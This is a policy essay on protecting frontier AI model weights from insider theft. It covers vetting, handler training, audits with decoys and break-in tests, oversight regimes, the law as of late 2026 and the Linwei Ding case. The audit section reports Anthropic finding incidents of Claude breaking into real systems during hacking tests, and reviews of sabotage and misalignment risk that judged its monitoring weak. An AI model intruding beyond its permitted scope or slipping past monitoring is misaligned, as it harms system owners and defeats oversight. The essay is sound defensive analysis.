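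Lyons has a point that a real spy could learn from the report what investigators had noticed. But the base-rate calculation suggests that nearly everyone a broad screen flags is innocent, and an innocent person needs to see the evidence to correct errors in it. Mitch and colleagues warn that incomplete or outdated government records can cause innocent people to be flagged. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive details and send the company only a recommendation. That would protect the investigation, but the employee would need a way to appeal to an official who could see the file, as people refused access to select agents can.

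Discrimination law also limits vetting. American employers generally may not reject applicants because of their national origin, so a company that stopped hiring Chinese-born engineers could break the law even if it did so for security reasons.

Monitoring raises separate problems because it continues for as long as someone has the job and mostly records innocent behaviour. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* says it is unclear whether its monitoring would be feasible under privacy laws in California and Illinois, and how to screen foreign citizens and overseas offices to an equivalent standard. A company can limit the intrusion by watching the protected systems closely and leaving employees' private lives alone. It would then detect unusual copying of the weights but miss a motive such as gambling debt.

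Strict monitoring may also silence people who have something important to report. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from speaking publicly about risks. Vetting could add to the pressure to stay silent, since an employee who loses a clearance may also lose their job.

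An honest critic can also look like an insider threat. NIST's guidance on insider programmes, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, says that disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues often come before insider crimes. An engineer who keeps objecting to an unsafe release may show both. If the engineer then collects documents for a regulator, the monitoring software may record the same pattern of downloads as a thief's.

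Suppressing such reports would weaken security as well as free speech. Mitch and colleagues list protected whistleblowing as one way a government regulator could check whether AI companies follow their own security rules. A company could let staff report concerns to a regulator or an independent office through a channel its security team can't read. It could also require someone outside the employee's management chain to approve any loss of clearance that follows a complaint. The channel should accept a description of the problem and the location of the evidence, so that nobody has to take weights or virus data out of the company to prove that it mishandles them.

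## Would training and certifying handlers help?

Vetting and access lists control who may handle a dangerous file, but a loyal employee who passes every check can still send it to the wrong server by mistake. Hazardous-materials and biosafety regimes also require training for people who handle dangerous material. The hazardous-materials rules specify that training in detail and leave employers to certify that staff have received it.

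### What hazmat employees must learn

Section 172.704 of the transport rules, in PHMSA's *Subpart H—Training* (2020), divides the instruction into five parts:

- General awareness covers the basic rules and how to recognise a hazardous material.
- Function-specific instruction covers the rules for the employee's own job, such as preparing shipping papers.
- Safety instruction covers emergency information, protection from exposure and ways to avoid accidents.
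- Security awareness covers how to recognise and respond to a possible threat.
- In-depth security instruction covers the company's security plan, including each person's duties and what to do after a breach. Only staff who handle the materials in the plan or help carry it out need this part.

New employees and people who change jobs within the company may start work before they finish the course if a properly instructed colleague supervises them directly and they finish within 90 days. Everyone repeats the course at least every three years. If the company revises its security plan, staff who need the in-depth part must retake it within 90 days.

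The employer can teach the course or pay someone else to teach it. Either way, it must test each employee "by appropriate means", a phrase that sets no format or pass mark. It then keeps a record of the employee's name, the completion date, the teaching materials, and the instructor's name and address. The record also includes a certification that the employee has completed the instruction and the test. PHMSA's *Guide to Developing a Hazmat Training Program* (2023) confirms that the employer or its representative makes this certification, so no outside examiner is needed.

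This arrangement suits an industry that ranges from airlines to people who own and drive a single truck, because function-specific training differs so much between jobs. But it also lets a company that is short of drivers decide whether its own drivers are ready.

In *Hazardous Materials* (2026), PHMSA stopped requiring security awareness training for workers who only make, repair or test packaging, because training them brings less security benefit than training people who handle the cargo. An AI company could similarly excuse staff who only query a model through an interface that hides its weights. If 200 of its 5,000 employees can reach the weights, a two-day course for those 200 would take 400 working days, compared with 10,000 for everyone.

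Letting new employees work under supervision before they finish training is a poor model for handling weights. A supervisor on a loading dock can see a new employee pick up the wrong drum, but someone supervising a weight handler could easily miss a single command that copies a file. New weight handlers should practise on harmless files and get access to weights only after they pass.

### An outside examiner

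In Britain, researchers who want to use de-identified official data in a trusted research environment need accreditation from outside their own organisation. The Office for National Statistics asks for a degree with substantial mathematics or statistics, or three years of quantitative research experience. Applicants must also take a course, Safe Researcher Training, on data security, personal responsibility and how published results can reveal confidential information. Three organisations teach it, using the same materials and a common test. The application then goes to a national panel for approval, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Accredited Researcher* (2019).

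Full accreditation lasts five years, and researchers must retake the test to renew it. People with less experience can get provisional accreditation for three years if a fully accredited colleague supervises their projects and accepts responsibility for any breach. According to an ONS consultation document, the authority may withdraw accreditation, and some wrongful disclosures of personal information are crimes.

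An outside examiner has less reason than an employer to pass someone whose work is urgent. A common test also lets one organisation rely on another's certificate. But an outsider knows less about a company's own systems, so a handler could pass a general test without knowing how to use the employer's transfer tool. An outside body could set a common test, and each AI company could run drills on its own machines.

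They shouldn't copy the British public register, which by law lists accredited researchers unless the authority agrees to leave someone out. Foreign intelligence services could use a public list of people with access to a company's weights to decide whom to approach. A private register that employers could query would serve the same purpose as the British one.

### Do courses change what people do?

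People who run safety courses often justify them by pointing to human error. PHMSA's guide says that human error contributes to most hazmat transport incidents. Federal experts quoted in FAA's *Training for Shippers & E-Commerce* believe that shippers who fail to declare dangerous goods most often do so through lack of knowledge. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that linked 69.3% of 309 laboratory incidents between 2000 and 2021 to procedural errors by staff. This evidence shows that mistakes are common, but not how many of them a course would prevent, because a technician who knows the right procedure may still make mistakes when tired.

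An experiment at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California, gives a better estimate for one kind of mistake. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed eight months of simulated phishing emails, which imitate attempts to trick people into clicking a harmful link. The hospital system randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups and sent them the emails. Employees in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw a short lesson, which was either static or interactive and either general or about the email that had fooled them.

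On average, the groups that got lessons clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of staff clicked at least once.

A reduction this small would hardly protect an AI company. Suppose an attacker emails 20 people who can reach the weights, and each has a 10% chance of clicking, which was about the typical rate in the experiment. The chance that at least one clicks is:

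1 − 0.9^20 = 88%

If lessons reduced each person's chance to 8.3%, the chance that at least one clicks would still be 82%.

One reason for the weak effect is that people barely looked at the lessons. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. People who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click later than people who were shown one but didn't finish it. They may have been more careful to begin with. But people who finished a static lesson showed no such improvement, which Ho and colleagues take as some evidence that the interactive lessons taught people something.

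Staff also had to take a yearly cybersecurity course. Those who had taken it recently clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months earlier. This result is weaker because the hospital system didn't randomise the course and had no group that never took it. Clicks are also a narrow measure, and the study didn't test whether instruction made people report suspicious emails faster. Still, the main finding fits an earlier 15-month study of 14,000 employees at another organisation, which found no benefit from similar lessons and some sign of harm.

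Studies of laboratory courses are more encouraging but much less rigorous. *Measuring training effectiveness of laboratory biosafety program* (Shrivastava, Stevens and colleagues, 2023) evaluated a five-day course in Johannesburg that 402 people attended between 2008 and 2014. In 2015, the team asked them about safety practices at their workplaces in the six months before and after the course. The share of positive answers rose from 50% to 84%.

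The analysis included answers from only 81 people, or 20%, and some of them were recalling events from seven years earlier. The study had no comparison group, and the team counted "not applicable" as a positive answer. The questions covered things like whether the laboratory had a safety committee, so the study can't show whether fewer people became infected.

*Does Virtual Reality Training Translate into Real-world Infection Prevention and Control Practice?* (Yamamoto, 2026) reviewed ten studies of immersive training in health care. Participants generally gained knowledge and performed better in simulations, but the studies provided little consistent evidence of lasting change at work. In the one study that involved only practising nurses and doctors, an ordinary lecture improved hand hygiene more than virtual reality did in the short term.

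Even a course that people remember may teach the wrong things. *The Biosafety Research Road Map*, a project by WHO, the World Organisation for Animal Health and the think tank Chatham House, found critical gaps in the evidence behind laboratory safety practices. Rules for handling model weights are newer, so a course on them would rest on even less experience.

### Mistakes and bad intentions

Training can help an engineer who doesn't know that a compressed copy needs the same protection as the original. It won't stop an engineer who plans to sell that copy, and could even help them do it, as knowing the accounting rules helped Leonid Smirnov. A general course for handlers should therefore explain how to report an alarm without revealing what triggers one.

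Training can still make theft harder by teaching the thief's colleagues what to look for. Under the two-person rule, for example, an approver who has never seen a normal transfer request is unlikely to notice a strange one.

Some incidents involve both a mistake and someone else's bad intentions. An honest employee may break a rule because an impostor deceives them or a manager pressures them. A course could give employees a clear procedure for refusing, although the phishing results suggest that a short lesson won't be enough.

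### What a certificate would test

A certificate for weight handlers could test four tasks that come up in the job, which would go beyond the general security training that Anthropic promised its staff in 2023.

| Task | Test | What counts as a pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading a label | Questions about sample files, including one without a label | Grades no file too low and protects the unlabelled one until someone has graded it |
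| Refusing an improper request | Unannounced messages during ordinary work | Refuses, checks with the supposed sender through a known channel and reports the message |
| Moving a file by the approved route | Transfer of a harmless file with a planted fault | Notices the fault and stops the transfer |
| Reporting a lapse | Exercise in which the handler finds a stray copy of the weights | Reports it promptly and leaves the evidence in place |

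Reading a label mostly requires knowledge, so an on-screen test is enough. The other three should be practical drills. In one randomised trial in Yamamoto's review, students who practised putting on and removing protective clothing in virtual reality did better than those who watched a video, and about as well as those taught in person. Moving weights, like putting on protective clothing, is a sequence of steps, and missing one can undo the rest.

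In the transfer drill, the handler might encrypt a dummy file, get a second approval and send it to another site, where the hash doesn't match. Someone in a hurry may assume that the hash tool is faulty and carry on, so the drill tests whether the handler stops.

For the improper request, an engineer might get a message, apparently from a vice-president, asking the engineer to copy the weights to a partner's server before a demonstration that evening and promising the second approval the next day. The engineer should refuse and call the vice-president on the number in the company directory.

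One refusal is weak evidence of competence. A handler who falls for 10% of such messages has a 90% chance of passing a single test and a 59% chance of passing five in a row. The company should therefore keep sending test messages after it issues the certificate, and should vary their difficulty, since the San Diego results show that almost anyone can look careful when the message is easy.

The reporting drill can test whether handlers know whom to tell, but not whether they would admit their own real mistakes. That probably depends on how their company treated the last person who did. A company that dismisses people for honest reports will soon receive fewer reports.

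### Why access should lapse with the certificate

At UC San Diego Health, an average of 16% of staff were overdue for the mandatory yearly course. An AI company could prevent this by having the system that releases decryption keys refuse any handler whose certificate has expired, so no manager would have to confront a colleague. People who have moved to other work and have no reason to renew would also lose access when their certificates expired.

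The company would need to stagger the expiry dates so that it doesn't lose all its custodians in the same week. ONS reminds researchers 60 days before expiry, which would be sensible here too.

Three or five years is probably too long between tests. Ho and colleagues describe earlier studies in which the gains from security courses disappeared after one to five months. A yearly certificate with short drills every few months would be a reasonable start, though the best interval is uncertain. If the company changes its transfer procedure, handlers should pass a drill on the new one before they use it, rather than within 90 days.

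### Will the certificate become paperwork?

A company in a hurry to release a model could certify people who had only clicked through some slides, and its records would look complete. Making the course compulsory doesn't solve this, because people can finish it without paying attention. Certifying individual handlers also doesn't fix inadequate funding or a lack of enforcement by management, the two causes that respondents to the biosafety survey most often blamed for problems in applying what they had learned.

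The best response is to rely on training as little as possible. Ho and colleagues conclude that technical measures would probably be a better use of money than phishing training. For example, a password manager that fills in a password only on the genuine website can protect someone who has already clicked a phishing link. For weights, the company's systems could automatically give each new copy the same label as its original and block transfers to unapproved machines. Handlers would then follow the rules in ordinary cases without having to remember them.

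Training would cover the cases that the automatic controls can't handle, such as an approval system outage, an unlabeled new type of file, or an order from someone with real authority to waive a rule. These cases are rare, so handlers get little practice with them unless the company provides it. The administrators who maintain the controls need the most thorough training, because one wrong setting could remove the protection from every file at once.

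A company would struggle to find out whether its own course worked. Ho and colleagues calculated that they needed about 2,100 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. A company with 200 weight handlers could not reliably detect a difference that large, let alone the 1.7 points found in San Diego. Several companies could pool their results if they used the same test, which is another reason to have an outside body set the test.

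## How could the rules be audited and enforced?

A certificate shows only that a handler knew the rules on the day of the test, so auditors have to check what handlers do day to day and whether the controls hold when someone deliberately breaks the rules.

Suppose an outside team has six weeks to audit a company where 200 people can reach the weights of a model graded High. The team should start with the written rules and the records, which are quick to check, then test the alarms, attempt a break-in and interview the staff.

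### Rules, labels and transfers

Auditors first check the company's rules against its hazard grades. If the company's policy requires SL3 protection for High models, the rules should include approval by more than one person and an insider-threat programme. Rules written for SL2 would fail this check.

The auditors then regrade some files themselves, starting with those most likely to be mislabeled, such as compressed copies and late checkpoints. They also search storage for copies that, like the forgotten smallpox vials, are missing from the inventory.

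Next they trace transfers. Say the company logged 20,000 transfers of protected files last year. The auditors pick 300 at random and look for the request, both approvals, matching hashes at each end and a recipient who was entitled to the file. Suppose all 300 are in order. If a fraction *p* of all transfers were faulty, the chance of drawing 300 good ones would be (1 − *p*)^300. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest fault rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

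(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.0099

The auditors can therefore be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1%. (For a sample with no faults, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.) Finding one fault would have raised the limit to about 1.6%.

Even a 1% fault rate would mean 200 faulty transfers out of 20,000. If exactly one of last year's transfers was a theft, the sample had only a 1.5% chance of including it. Random sampling works well for estimating how often staff make mistakes but poorly for detecting a rare theft, so the auditors should also check every transfer in the riskiest groups, such as all copies that left the weight enclave on a portable drive.

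None of this covers transfers that nobody logged, even if the log is tamper-evident. To find them, auditors have to work backwards from records that a thief is less likely to control, such as the byte counter at the network exit, the key server's list of files it unlocked, and the door records. If the counter shows that 2.6 terabytes left in March but the logged transfers add up to 2.1, somebody has to explain the other half a terabyte, which is the size of the compressed copy in the earlier example.

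Anthropic ran into a version of this problem in 2026 when it searched for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during hacking tests. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts (records of a model's work) in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The scan relied on a search by AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic found this set in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and it contained a fourth incident.

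The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found no further case as serious. Even a careful reading of Anthropic's first selection of transcripts would have missed the fourth incident, which lay outside that selection. Anthropic found the incident because it was preparing records for an outsider.

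### Decoys and break-ins

The auditors can test the alarms by planting a decoy, such as a file of random numbers with the name, size and label of a real model, and having a tester try to copy it out. They record whether an alarm went off, how long staff took to respond and whether they knew what to do. If nobody reads the alarm until the next morning, the site fails the test even if the software worked, because a thief with a portable drive needs only about half an hour to copy a model.

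Catching a few decoys doesn't prove much, because a system that catches only three-quarters of attempts would still catch ten in a row about 6% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90%, the auditors need 29 catches and no misses. For 99%, they need 299, which is too many for a six-week visit, but a program could make several attempts a week all year by different routes and leave the auditors to check the results. As few employees as possible should know the schedule.

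Regular tests also reveal controls that have stopped working without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's report, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automatic filter for dangerous content. Weekly planted requests would probably have exposed such a gap within a month, provided that some of them took the unprotected route.

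For the break-in, the auditors need professional attackers and written permission that sets out what the attackers may touch. The attackers should make one attempt from outside and another from an ordinary engineer's account, because SL3 is supposed to stop insiders too. They should target the weakest place where the company keeps the weights, which may be a research cluster. To prove they got in, they can bring back a secret phrase stored beside the weights, since taking the weights would create the kind of copy the rules are meant to prevent.

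A successful break-in by auditors proves that a route exists and can expose a false claim to SL5 protection. A failed attempt could hardly confirm that such a claim is true, because a foreign intelligence service might spend a year on an operation that the auditors tried for three weeks. The service can also bribe or threaten an employee, which the auditors can't do.

### Private interviews

Some breaches leave records that look normal. If two colleagues agree to approve each other's requests without reading them, every request will still have a second approval, and the people involved may be the only ones who know that the requests weren't reviewed.

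The auditors should therefore interview handlers without managers or company lawyers present, and choose the handlers at random so that an invitation doesn't mark anyone as a complainer. Asking people to show how they approved their last request will reveal more than asking whether they follow the rules. The auditors can also compare the answers with the logs. If an approver describes reading every request closely but the logs show 40 approvals in ten minutes, the auditors should ask the approver to explain the discrepancy.

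For most widespread habits, even a modest number of interviews would include someone who knows about them. If 20 of the 200 handlers know about a forbidden shortcut and the auditors interview 30 at random, there is about a 97% chance that at least one of the 30 knows. Whether that person mentions it depends on trust, so the auditors should report the practice without naming the person. If only two handlers know, the chance of interviewing at least one of them is about 28%, and both have a reason to lie.

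### Where other regimes went wrong

In a 2025 study of American security regimes, Mitch and colleagues identified four things the regimes needed: a lead body with enough authority, money and expertise; clear requirements; a way to verify compliance; and consequences for breaking the rules. Each of these failed in at least one of their cases.

The electricity industry ran a voluntary security and reliability regime for years, and some companies didn't fully follow it because nobody could make them. The industry body itself asked for legal powers, which Congress granted in 2005. Health privacy rules have legal force, but there have been too few staff to enforce them. The number of investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, at one point to 60, while complaints and breaches rose substantially. With 60 investigators, each would have been responsible for about 17,000 of the more than one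 million organisations the rules cover.

Scheduled checks can still miss serious flaws. Businesses that accept payment cards rely partly on automated scans of their networks to show that they meet the industry's standard. When researchers tested the scanners, some did not consistently detect known flaws, and businesses with serious weaknesses had received certificates. Auditors of AI companies should test their tools on a system with planted flaws before they rely on a clean result.

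Letting companies certify themselves worked worse. The Department of Defense used to take its contractors' word that they met its cybersecurity rules. In 2019, auditors examined a sample of contractors and found that they had applied the rules inconsistently. Some lacked multifactor authentication, one of the most basic controls on RAND's list for AI. The department now requires many contractors to pass an outside assessment before they can win a contract. Health officials also found inconsistent compliance when they began to audit organisations that had been assessing themselves.

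The rules for chemical plants show how requirements can become outdated and then unenforceable. They set 18 security goals and let each plant choose how to meet them, which suited an industry with very different sites. But the government went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for the plants, and some operators found it no longer relevant. In 2023, the law behind the programme expired, and the agency in charge could no longer enforce the rules. A decade is a very long time in AI security, so a law on handling weights would need to schedule regular revisions of its technical rules, and its enforcement powers should preferably not expire.

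Mitch and colleagues also compare detailed instructions with broad goals. Detailed instructions are easier to follow and audit, but companies may follow them mechanically and assume they are secure. Broad goals fit more situations but can let companies do too little, so the regulator has to judge every plan. Several regimes use both. For model weights, it would be sensible to set exact rules on who may approve a copy, because an auditor needs a yes or no answer there, and broader goals for insider threat programmes, which depend on a company's size and staff.

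Regulators usually give an organisation a deadline to fix a fault, and seldom fine or suspend it unless the violation is serious or repeated. Some also publish failures. The US health department, for example, lists every health-data breach that affects more than 500 people on a web page nicknamed the "wall of shame".

If suspending an AI company meant shutting down a model that millions of people use, a regulator might never do it, and the company would know that. The regulator could instead freeze new copies, new access approvals and transfers between sites until the company fixes the fault. This would disrupt the company's researchers the same day without affecting customers.

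### Four options for AI

Mitch and colleagues describe four ways to organise oversight of AI companies' security.

| Option | Who checks | What happens after a failure | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government standards for all developers of high-risk models | A new Commerce Department institute, with audits, site inspections and its own break-in tests | Correction plan, rising penalties, suspension of operations, publicity | High | High | High |
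| Authorisation to sell AI to the government | Outside assessors and regular scans | Correction plan, loss of authorisation | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Outside auditors and regular scans, with review by an industry committee | Correction plan, loss of the certificate, publicity | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody outside the company | Nothing formal | Low | Low | Low |

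Only the first option would cover companies that did not want to take part. It would also be the most expensive, and Mitch and colleagues warn that strict rules could shut out small companies or favour foreign competitors. They say the choice depends on how much harm policymakers think frontier AI could do.

Authorisation for federal use gives companies a reason to follow the rules only to the extent that they want federal customers. Industry certification has worked where one member's weakness costs all the others money, as with payment-card fraud. AI companies have less reason to police each other, because the theft of one company's weights could seriously endanger the public while doing little damage to its rivals, and might even benefit one of them.

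The options can also follow one another. Electricity companies first wrote their own standards, which the government later approved and made compulsory. AI companies could start certifying each other now and give a future regulator a tested set of rules. The danger is that the regulator never requires more than the industry's version. Auditors found that the grid's cybersecurity standards didn't fully cover the best practice set out by a leading standards organisation.

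### How far do outsiders get now?

METR's work is probably the nearest thing to an outside inspection at a frontier AI company. In early 2026 it ran a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In March it also read an unredacted Anthropic report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

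In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They considered Anthropic's report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

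The reviewers had the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Those examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even if every sentence in the public version was accurate, someone who read only that version would have trusted the monitoring too much.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Their review covered part of the first step of the audit described above. They did not trace files or test alarms, and weight security was not their subject. The report's contents page shows less than a page on model weight security in the appendix to the section they reviewed. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

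Access has since become much deeper. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before that review, announced that a METR team would get "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team has six people, with company equipment and desks. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), adds that Anthropic can no longer veto what METR publishes and may demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

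Two publications in November indicate what greater access can achieve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged that they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR could make this judgment because it had seen a private version of the report and much other unpublished data. Outsiders who can dispute a company's own grade are valuable for handling rules, because the grade determines the level of protection.

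Readers can check much less of this than METR could. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. For this assessment, the company could remove any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had announced in October.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. It is, in Gyges's view, too small and too close to the company, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre shared with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside from an audit.

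The essay appeared a month before Anthropic gave up its veto, but its point about authority still applies. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't ask its examiners to leave. The objection about friendships is stronger when the auditor has to make a judgement. A friendly evaluator might be lenient without realising it about whether a catastrophe is unlikely, but has much less room for leniency in reporting whether an alarm went off when a tester copied a decoy.

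### Keeping the auditors from becoming a leak

An auditor's notes would be very useful to a thief because they record which alarms failed, which approvers don't read requests and where the forgotten copies are.

Auditors rarely need the dangerous material. They can trace a transfer with hashes, approvals and log entries, and prove a break-in with a planted phrase. Checking the label on a set of virus measurements may require opening the file, but they can do that inside a trusted research environment, as researchers do. They should do all their other work on the company's machines too, and take away only their conclusions. METR's team already works on equipment that Anthropic supplies.

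The auditors also need the same vetting as the handlers whose records they read, but six more people is a small addition to 200. An auditing firm that serves several AI companies is a greater worry, because one disloyal employee could learn the weaknesses of all of them. Such a firm should use a separate team for each client and keep no combined file of findings.

But auditors also need to be independent of the company. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. An auditor who meets these criteria still depends on the company in other ways when working on its laptops, in its offices and with its permission. The company could, for example, monitor the laptops and learn which employees had talked to the auditor. Auditors should keep some records, such as interview notes, where the company can't read them, and leave out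 any description of how to get round a control.

Publishing audit results creates another conflict, because naming a company that failed puts pressure on it, but describing the failure helps attackers. The auditors could publish the overall verdict immediately and withhold the details until the company has fixed the fault. A fixed deadline, perhaps 90 days, would stop the company from putting off the repair to postpone embarrassment. If it missed the deadline, the auditors would announce that a serious fault remained, without saying where.

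Someone outside the company must be able to judge what it removes from a report. Otherwise, the company could hide an embarrassing finding by calling it sensitive. METR's November assessment includes a table showing which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. California's law lets developers redact their published safety documents, but they must describe and justify what they removed and keep the full version for five years. A regulator with cleared staff could also read the full version.

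Audits of handling rules could probably be more open than METR's assessment of research. Anthropic said it made the November redactions to avoid speeding up other AI developers. An audit finding such as the share of access requests that its staff approve unread would not help a competitor train a better model, though it would help a thief until the company fixed the problem.

### The law in December 2026

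The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the model and the machines that hold it. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers a voluntary way to comply. Under its Safety and Security chapter, developers specify the kinds of attacker they intend to stop, which must include insiders. The measures for unreleased weights include a register of where they are stored and background checks on people who could gain access. The security commitment no longer applies to a model once a more capable one is free to download.

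Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to demand documents, evaluate models and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not provide for routine inspections of the sites where companies store their weights.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how they protect unreleased weights from theft or alteration by people inside or outside the company. The law also protects some employees who report serious dangers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous reporting channel. However, nobody inspects the companies, and a developer has to report stolen weights to the state only if the theft leads to death or injury.

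The state's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about half of one per cent of the reported cost of training Google's Gemini Ultra. A company that saved $5 million by skipping a control would still be $4 million better off if the state caught it and imposed the maximum for one violation. The European maximum for a company with a turnover of $20 billion would be $600 million.

Section 1513 of the US defence act for 2026 directs the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys and to put it into contracts. The framework must address insider threats as well as theft and tampering. The framework binds a company only as a defence contractor, and whether anyone inspects the company depends on the contract. The outside assessments that many defence contractors must already pass would be an obvious model for these inspections.

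The Commerce Department's June order on foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 covered insiders, but it singled them out by nationality, regardless of their access or conduct. It left Anthropic to carry it out without an inspector.

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord. Each company must set up an internal safety monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, with no penalty for missing the date, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). A Chinese news report, *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (IT之家, 2026), says the companies have until the end of January to write standards for their internal controls and set up committees to review their compliance. The auditors could therefore start work a month before there is an agreed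 standard to audit against. According to the same report, the accord has yet to define the "key areas" that the controls must monitor, so it isn't clear whether the auditors will look at the custody of weights.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress that would go further. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Both rely on independent organisations to verify what companies do. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before even the companies' own staff could use them.

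| Measure | Status | Does it cover insiders? | Does anyone inspect? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Act binding, code voluntary | Yes, including background checks | The Commission can demand documents and evaluate models |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Yes, in the company's own framework | No |
| US defence act for 2026, section 1513 | In force, through contracts | Yes | Depends on the contract |
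| June order on Claude Fable 5 | Lifted on 30 June | Foreign staff only | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Undecided | Auditors hired by the companies |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Not a main provision | Independent verification organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Not a main provision | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Not a main provision | Government evaluators inside companies |

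The measures that most clearly cover insiders involve little or no inspection, and the bills with the strongest inspection mostly concern what a model can do. Under the SAFE AI Act, an evaluator inside a company could spend months testing a model's knowledge of viruses without asking who had copied its weights. Congress could close much of this gap by giving these evaluators the right to see transfer logs, run decoy tests and interview handlers.

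Congress may not act soon. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, by mid-September, none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Hashim and colleagues note that even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

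## Which insider threats remain?

An audit tests a company's controls only against thefts its auditors have thought of. Real insiders choose their own targets and methods, so their cases are a useful check on audits. Four cases stand out: an engineer who took documents from Google, an engineer whom prosecutors accuse of bugging OpenAI, and two leaks of model weights that developers had shared with people they trusted.

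### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), prosecutors said he began stealing from Google three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was courting him.

Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes the documents as covering the design of Google's AI chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and a network card that carries data between machines. It mentions no model weights. The documents would have helped someone build the computers that train and run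 large models.

By early 2023, while still employed by Google, Ding was founding an AI company in China and acting as its chief executive. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he told potential investors that he could build his own AI supercomputer by adapting Google's technology. In December 2023, he downloaded the documents to his own computer, and he resigned less than two weeks later.

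According to the 2024 indictment, Google found Ding's first uploads at the end of December 2023, about 19 months after he made them, and only after learning that he had presented his company to investors in Beijing.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding had intended or known that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria upheld the theft convictions, although Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes him as calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

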